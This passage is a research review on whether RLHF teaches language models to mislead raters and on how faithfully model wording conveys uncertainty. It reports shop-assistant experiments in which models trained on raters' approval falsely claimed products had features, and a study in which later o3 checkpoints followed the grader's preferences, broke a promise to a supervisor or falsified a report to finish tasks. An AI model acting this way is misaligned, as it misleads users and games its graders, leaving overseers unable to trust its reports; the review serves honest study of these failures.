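In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and found that the reward models had never received the passages. The model in training received only the beginning of each passage, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could only reward arguments for sounding plausible. They repeated the Chatbot Arena run with full passages, a newer model and reasoning before the answer, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

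Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long texts is common in reinforcement learning, and that a reward model without the passage imitates raters who have no time to check a long article. Some raters do work that way, but the raters in their own study had the passage. The results are best read as showing what happens when both the model and the reward model have little information about the correct answer.

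Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so the corrected run doesn't show that the problem disappears under better conditions. The model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and its wrong answers may have become more convincing. The objection also applies less to the programming experiment, because only about a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the length limit.

### Persuading, deceiving and ignoring the truth

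Suppose a shop's AI assistant tells a customer that a television has an OLED screen. The assistant persuades the customer if the customer comes to believe this, whether or not it's true. It deceives the customer if it has the information that the screen is not OLED and makes the claim to hide this. It is indifferent to the truth if it would have made the same claim whatever type of screen the television had.

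Approval rates measure only persuasion. To distinguish deception from indifference to the truth, researchers have to compare what a model claims with what it internally treats as true. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for shop assistants like the one in the example. Its title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that disregards whether it is true.

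The Llama models came from an earlier experiment, which Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in *RLHS*. The assistant knew the features of three products. The customer wanted one particular feature and saw at most the products' prices. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and picked the better of two conversations. Its choices, 10,000 for each setting, served as the feedback for RLHF.

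*Machine Bullshit* controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. The table shows how often the Llama 3 8B assistant claimed this product had the feature the customer wanted.

| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Growth in the odds of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 6-fold |
| The feature is not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 21-fold |
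| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 16-fold |

A uniform reward for saying yes would multiply the odds by about the same factor in each row, but the odds grew much more for claims that were false or had no support. For Llama 2 7B, the factors ranked in the same order, at about 5, 13 and 11. These factors are only a rough test because averaging over many products can distort them. The customer couldn't check any of the claims before buying, so the comparison varies what the assistant knew, not what the rater could verify.

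The same data include the closest thing in these studies to a count of hedges. When the feature was not specified, the assistant left the matter open in 62.3% of replies before RLHF and 9.7% afterwards.

Sometimes, though, the assistant replaced the admission with a hedged claim. In one example, a customer asked for an OLED television, and two of the options had no panel type listed. Before RLHF, the assistant pointed this out. Afterwards, it said these options "could potentially deliver superior picture quality", which still encourages the customer to think they are OLED.

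An AI judge found that such vague qualifiers increased by 26.8% after RLHF, unsupported claims by 55.6%, and statements that were true but misleading by 57.8%. These counts are rough, because people who labelled examples of these categories agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. After RLHF, misleading truths were the behaviour most strongly associated with bad purchases, and vague qualifiers were no longer significantly associated with them. The assistant had therefore learned several ways to please customers, some of which involved more hedging.

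### How the index measures indifference

Liang and colleagues measure indifference with what they call the Bullshit Index:

index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's belief in a statement and its claim about that statement, which counts as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The estimate of the model's belief comes from the probability it gives when answering a multiple-choice question about the feature.

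If a model claims what it believes, r is close to 1 and the index is close to 0. If it consistently lies, r is close to −1 and the index is still close to 0, because its claims depend just as closely on its beliefs. The index approaches 1 only when claims have little to do with beliefs.

RLHF raised the index by 0.285. According to Liang and colleagues, the model's beliefs about the products remained informative, but its claims followed them less closely. The researchers therefore describe the change as growing indifference to the truth, rather than ignorance or systematic lying.

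The index has a weakness that matters for this reading, because it can rise when an assistant lowers its threshold for making a claim, even if its beliefs stay the same. Suppose an assistant assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 to four televisions having a feature. If it claims the feature whenever the probability is above 0.5, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If the threshold is 0.15 instead, it claims the feature for three of the four, r falls to 0.65, and the index rises to 0.35.

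The second assistant's claims still depend entirely on its beliefs. It only needs less confidence to say yes, but the index has risen by more than it did in the experiment. The Llama 3 assistant's claims also still depended partly on the truth, since after RLHF it claimed the feature for 98% of the products that had it and 68% of those that lacked it. "Less constrained by the truth" would be a safer description than "indifferent".

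### The philosophical argument for indifference

*The Polite Liar* argues from the structure of RLHF that models trained this way are indifferent to truth. It starts from Frankfurt's observation that liars have to keep track of the truth to know what to hide, while bullshitters don't. The reward in RLHF comes from judgments of helpfulness, fluency and tone. The essay argues that none of these measures truth, so training favours answers that sound sincere and knowledgeable whether or not the model has any basis for them. On this account, the model isn't really a liar, despite the title, because it needs no intention to deceive.

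Liang and colleagues accept the indifference but also treat AI systems as agents with "effective" beliefs and intentions, inferred from the systems' internal probabilities and the outcomes the systems favour. They also call a claim deceptive if it says a product has a feature when the information is negative or missing. By the stricter definition in the television example, a claim about a missing specification is unsupported but need not be deceptive. Falsely claiming a feature that the assistant knows the product lacks is a better candidate for deception, but the experiment doesn't show whether the assistant does this to hide anything.

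I think the weakest premise of *The Polite Liar* is that truth has no influence on the reward. Raters mark down the errors they notice. In the corrected run by Chandna and colleagues, a reward model trained on ordinary users' votes made the answers considerably more accurate once the passages were available. The essay's argument works better if it claims that truth influences the reward only as far as the rater can check it. Indifference to truth should then be worst on the answers that raters find hardest to verify.

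### Ratings before and after the purchase

An experiment in *RLHS* varied what a simulated customer knew when rating a conversation. In ordinary RLHF, the customer rated the conversation as soon as it ended. In hindsight simulation, the customer rated it only after choosing a product and learning whether it had the required feature. The same model played the customer in both cases.

The researchers scored each purchase by its real value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid, for a maximum of 1.

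With immediate ratings, Llama 2 7B's satisfaction scores rose throughout training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. With hindsight ratings, both rose, and the average value ended positive. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three options had. The model trained on immediate ratings answered that two of them had it, while the one trained on hindsight ratings answered that none did.

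This is good evidence that feedback can teach a model to make false claims because the rater can't check them. The effect also spread beyond the shop conversations used in training. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the model trained on immediate ratings did worse than the starting model. The one trained on hindsight ratings did better.

However, the experiment varied the information available to one simulated rater, not the kind of person doing the rating. It also measured purchases and truthfulness, which don't capture how assertively the model answers. "I'm afraid none of these has 8K" and "None of these has 8K" would lead a customer to the same purchase and receive the same value.

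### Checkpoints that side with the grader

The models in these experiments didn't need any representation of the rater. A model could go further by learning to work out what its grader scores highly and then acting on that. A grader here is any automated process that scores a model's output, including a program that tests code.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested this possibility in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used saved checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, to see whether a checkpoint's behaviour would change if its beliefs about the grader changed.

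The researchers taught models the grader's preference by training copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. Stating the preference in the prompt would be a poor test, since a model might recognize the set-up or disbelieve the statement. One copy learned that the grader preferred, say, double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. Another copy learned the reverse. If the first copy then used double quotation marks more often than the second, it was following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

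The documents include a second party's preference because, in early trials that gave only one party's, models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model that used the grader's favourite style might then have been trying to please its users rather than the grader. Putting the two preferences in conflict removes this ambiguity.

Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the grader was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The models' choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on some tests and mixed on others. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party but did poorly with the model trained to please users.

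A second experiment was about honesty instead of code style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

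In each case, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it learned from any documents, so the documents about task completion hardly changed its behaviour. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty caused a large change. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, gave similar results.

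These results concern graders in general and aren't direct evidence about confident wording. Højmark and colleagues didn't count hedges, measure confidence or compare easy-to-check answers with hard-to-check ones. The grader in their documents scored code automatically, so the experiment didn't test persuasion of human raters either. It does provide evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on what it believes the grader rewards, and that this dependence can grow during reinforcement learning. Such a model could, in principle, sound sure for one grader and doubtful for another.

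### The missing experiment

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly tested whether models learn to word their answers more confidently where raters can't check them. Researchers could test this with existing methods by training two copies of a model on the same questions and full source passages. Raters would see the passages for one copy but not the other. The researchers would then count hedges and strengtheners separately in right and wrong answers.

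If models learn to persuade selectively, hedges should disappear mainly from wrong answers given by the copy whose raters did not have the passage, even after controlling for the model's own token probabilities.

Documents like those Højmark and colleagues used could be the basis for a second test. One copy of a checkpoint could be taught that graders reward firm answers and users want doubts stated, and another copy could be taught the reverse. If later checkpoints followed the grader's supposed preference more closely than earlier ones, their confident wording would depend on what they expected graders to reward. If both copies hedged equally, the wording would more likely be a fixed habit, provided that the copies had absorbed the documents and recalled them during the test.

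## Whether a model's wording tracks its own uncertainty

If confident wording is a fixed habit, a model's tone should change little as its uncertainty varies. Researchers call the match between tone and uncertainty faithfulness. It differs from calibration, because a model that is consistently wrong about something and sounds sure of it is faithful but badly calibrated.

### Scoring the match

The usual measure, as Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, apply it, splits an answer into separate claims. A second language model scores how decisively the answer words each claim, from 0 to 1. The researchers then draw 20 more answers to the same question, and the second model judges whether each one supports the claim (1), contradicts it (0) or leaves it open (0.5). The average of these judgements is the model's confidence in the claim. The faithfulness of the whole answer is:

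1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model answers, "Port Vila is the capital of Vanuatu. It lies on the island of Efate," and each sentence scores 1 for decisiveness because it is a plain statement. All 20 new answers support the first claim, but only 9 support the second, while 9 contradict it and 2 don't mention the island. Confidence is 1 for the first claim and (9 + 2 × 0.5) / 20 = 0.5 for the second, so faithfulness is 1 − (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. If the model had written "I think it lies on Efate" and the judge had scored that at 0.6 for decisiveness, faithfulness would have been 0.95. Both claims are true, but that doesn't affect the score.

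The judge is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for a human reader. Its scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.67 for short hedged answers and 0.68 for longer texts. Agreement among repeated answers is also only a proxy for certainty, because a model that makes the same mistake 20 times counts as certain.

To score a model on a set of questions, Liu, Yona and colleagues group its answers by confidence and give each group equal weight. If the answers cover the full range of confidence, a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, while one that always sounds half sure scores about 0.75 because its tone is on average 0.25 away from its confidence. A score can therefore rise from 0.5 to 0.75 even if the wording carries no information about the model's uncertainty.

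### A weak link in 2024

An early study found little connection between how certain a model was and how assertive it sounded. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 label political statements as true or false, explain each label and give an uncertainty score. A version of GPT-4o trained on human ratings then scored how assertive the explanations sounded. The correlation between certainty and assertiveness was 0.3.

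In a second test, which included a survey of 467 people, the correlation between how assertive the explanations sounded and GPT-4's internal certainty was only about 0.06. That figure is misleadingly low because GPT-4o had rewritten each explanation in a more assertive and a less assertive version, so most of the variation in tone was deliberate and unrelated to GPT-4's certainty. Among the explanations with their original wording, the correlation was 0.14. The study's measure of internal certainty is also a number the model stated, so the comparison is between two things the model wrote.

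### How far prompting repairs the wording

*MetaFaith* tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. When the models were given no instruction about uncertainty, their average faithfulness ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. They often wrote no hedges and sounded almost fully decisive, even when they gave different answers to the same question.

Asking the models to express uncertainty helped a little. With the best of four short prompts for each question set, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. The researchers also tried longer system prompts that described the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedges. On PopQA, a trivia set with many obscure subjects, these prompts raised GPT-4o-Mini from 0.57 with a short prompt to 0.75, and Llama 3.1 70B from 0.53 to between 0.72 and 0.74. Prompts that kept the hedging advice but dropped the description of self-awareness produced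 between half and four fifths of the gain.

None of the PopQA scores exceeded 0.75, the score a model would get by sounding half sure of every answer. The improvement could therefore come largely from a softer tone in all answers. A later study by two members of the same group, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026), supports this explanation. It found that a prompt of this kind reduced the differences in confidence between a model's hedges. The measure of these differences fell from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

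Human annotators preferred answers from the longer prompts to answers from a short prompt 83% of the time. But the short prompt also asked for uncertainty, so this doesn't show whether people would prefer a hedged answer to a plain one.

### The same measure across the Tülu 3 stages

*MetaFaith* also includes the Tülu 3 checkpoints, whose confident errors increased at every stage of post-training. The table's last column gives the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence across the ten question sets and five prompts.

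| Checkpoint | Faithfulness, no prompt | Faithfulness, best short prompt | Correlation of tone and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| After SFT | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| After DPO | 0.40 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| After RLVR | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

Liu, Yona and colleagues conclude that Tülu 3 became more faithful with each training stage. This holds only for the results with the best prompt, where faithfulness rose by a total of 0.03 after SFT. Without a prompt, faithfulness fell slightly.

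The correlations are more informative, because a constant tone can't raise them. The base model's wording was more decisive when its answers were more consistent. SFT weakened this correlation, and after DPO it was indistinguishable from zero. This is what we would expect if preference training taught the model a uniform tone.

But each correlation was computed from only 50 averages, not from individual answers. The pattern also doesn't appear in the study's other base model, Qwen2.5 7B, whose correlation was already only 0.14. And if DPO made the model's repeated answers agree nearly everywhere, there would be little variation in confidence for the wording to track.

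### What a hedge means in a model's own usage

A model could use hedges differently from people and still use them consistently. If it wrote "perhaps" only when about 80% of its repeated answers agreed, a reader could learn to read "perhaps" as 80%. Liu and Cohan tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 question sets. They calculated a model's average confidence when it used each hedge on one part of a question set, then checked how well that average predicted its confidence in other sentences with the same hedge.

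Within one set of questions, the predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average. Across different sets, the average error was 0.12 to 0.29, and GPT-5's rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A reader who had learned what GPT-5's hedges meant on one subject would therefore often misjudge them on another.

At first sight, most models at least ranked their phrases in a stable order. Qwen3 32B's rankings on different question sets had an average correlation of 0.88. But the researchers had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.27, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell from 0.86 to 0.39. These models distinguished between hedging and not hedging much more reliably than between one hedge and another. (Qwen3 1.7B was an exception, with no drop.)

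### Reasoning models that sound unsure

A model's wording can also become less decisive without a similar drop in its estimated confidence. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared two chat models with versions given further SFT on long worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of Qwen2.5 7B's reasoning fell from 0.96 to 0.58. A confidence estimate that draws on the model's hidden states barely changed (0.91 to 0.93), and one based on token probabilities fell much less, from 0.91 to 0.82. Llama 3.1 8B's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while both estimates rose.

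The retrained models apparently picked up the self-questioning style of DeepSeek-R1's solutions without becoming less confident. This stage used no raters, so imitation alone can change a model's tone without a matching change in its confidence.

The confidence estimates are less reliable here than for short answers. A sentence such as "Wait, let me check that" expresses doubt, but each word in it may be predictable, so token probabilities can be high even when the model is unsure of its answer. Across the study, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with token-based confidence over whole solutions, but only 0.10 with an estimate from repeated sampling. Whether a reasoning model counts as faithful therefore depends heavily on which confidence estimate is used.

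Prompts that had raised faithfulness in ordinary chat models had roughly no effect on it in reasoning models. Even perfectly faithful wording would not have prevented many errors. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got 63% of competition mathematics problems right but only 6% of a set of very hard expert questions. Its confidence, measured by the consistency of its sampled answers, fell only from 0.73 on the mathematics problems to 0.65 on the expert questions. The decisiveness of its wording fell more, from 0.83 to 0.68, but both remained far too high.

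### Stated confidence and hedging in models of 2026

Two studies from late 2026 compare the confidence models express with whether they are right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) had six models match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to their writers, aged 17, 28 and 45, and state a confidence level for each match. The first two columns of figures come from the version with no background information, and the correlations pool four versions of the task.

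| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Correlation of confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0.02 |

Claude Fable 5 was underconfident. GPT-5.6 Sol, which declined to answer in 15 sessions, had an average confidence nearly equal to its accuracy. But within each model, higher confidence was at best a very weak sign that an answer was right, and three models were right less often when they were more confident.

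The task was unusual and used only three texts. Lee chose them because the youngest writer's answer was formal and hedged, which most of the models took as a sign of an adult. The more than one thousand sessions mostly repeated the same few judgements, so the correlations are weak evidence of how these models state confidence on ordinary factual questions.

In the second study, *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) looked at whether models hedge without being asked to. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge. Only 2.1% used assertive wording such as "definitely", and the rest were plain statements or had mild qualifiers such as "generally". This matches the preference data that Zhou and colleagues examined, in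 which raters penalized hedges but didn't reward strengtheners.

Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but the wording only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56).

Each question also had a version with a key detail missing, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" without the chief's name. The models asked for clarification or declined in about a third of these cases and otherwise guessed. The error rate among attempted answers rose from 39% to 52%. The models hedged 27% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22% to the complete ones, but chance could explain that difference. The study shows that the wording failed to warn users. It doesn't establish that the wording misrepresented the models' own uncertainty, because Sadi and colleagues had no access to token probabilities and didn't draw repeated answers, so the models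 may have been consistent in their guesses.

For its October 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Someone who asks a question only once can't see how the answer varies from day to day, so only the answer's wording could reveal that variation.

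### Training a model to report its uncertainty

Reinforcement learning has produced larger gains than prompting. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to put a confidence number after each sentence. The main reward compares this number with how consistently the model repeats the sentence's information in its other answers, whereas the Brier reward of Damani and colleagues compares a model's stated confidence with whether its answer is correct.

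The method also has the model predict how faithful its numbers are. For answers with above-average faithfulness, training multiplies that part of the learning signal by 1 + Z, where:

Z = 1 − (predicted faithfulness − actual faithfulness)²

A perfect prediction doubles the signal, but a prediction that is off by 0.5 still multiplies it by 1.75. Any answer with above-average faithfulness therefore gets most of the boost, however well the model predicted it.

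The researchers trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten question sets. The table shows average faithfulness.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Prompt from *MetaFaith* | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Reinforcement learning without self-prediction | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning with self-prediction | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| The same, with hedges instead of numbers | 0.82 | 0.83 |

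With *MetaFaith* prompts, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. The small trained models scored higher than both, including on mathematics and science questions unlike those in training.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. Llama's starting scores on all ten question sets are identical to those in *MetaFaith*, which used the best short prompts and an older version of the measure. The newer version averages only over the range of confidence that a model uses. If that range runs from 0.4 to 1, a constant tone of 0.7 would score 0.85. A breakdown on PopQA provides better evidence. The trained models' numbers followed their sampled confidence at every level, while the original models did badly at low confidence.

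The training also did not change how the models usually worded their answers. For the last row, a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, added hedges to the answers to match the numbers.

### Steering assertiveness from inside

Researchers can change tone more directly by steering, which means adding a direction to a model's internal activations or removing it. Tsujimura and Tagade (2025), in *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, looked for such directions in Llama 3.2 1B. They first trained the model to rate how assertive a text sounds, using 645 texts such as newspaper comments and Reddit arguments. The activations for the most assertive texts fell into two groups, which the researchers labelled emotional and logical with the help of ChatGPT's summaries.

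Removing the emotional direction made the model's ratings less accurate for most kinds of text, while removing the logical direction mainly affected the logical texts. But only 25 texts counted as highly assertive, so each group was tiny. The intervention also changed how the model rated texts rather than how it worded its own answers. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can represent two kinds of assertive writing separately, but not that overconfident answers have two causes.

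If adding a direction turned a model's "It's Luganville" into "It might be Luganville", this would show that the model can vary its tone without changing its answer. The main question, where its usual tone came from, would still be open, because a base model has to predict both timid and boastful writers and so may represent assertiveness before it is trained on raters' preferences.

Adding the same amount of a hedging direction to every answer would soften right and wrong answers alike. For the hedges to be faithful, the steering strength has to depend on an estimate of the model's uncertainty. If that estimate comes from repeated sampling, the researchers, rather than the model, supply the link between uncertainty and wording.

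### Habit or missing knowledge

If a prompt alone makes a model hedge the answers it is unsure of and state the others plainly, the model already had information about its uncertainty but did not express it by default. A prompt that only makes the model hedge more often doesn't support this conclusion. The *MetaFaith* results are therefore suggestive at best, since a uniformly softer tone could explain much of the gain.

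The reinforcement learning results are stronger evidence that a usable signal exists, because training on trivia improved the numbers on mathematics too. But training can create an ability, so these results don't prove that the signal was fully available beforehand. The probes that Huang and colleagues trained also suggest that such a signal exists, because they could still partly separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones after long preference training.

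A model could have learned to answer without hedging from raters who penalize hedges or from plainly worded SFT examples. A model that selectively used confident wording when it was uncertain would also have information about its uncertainty that its wording didn't convey.

Comparing faithfulness scores for easily checked and hard-to-check answers at the same sampled confidence could help researchers detect such bluffing.
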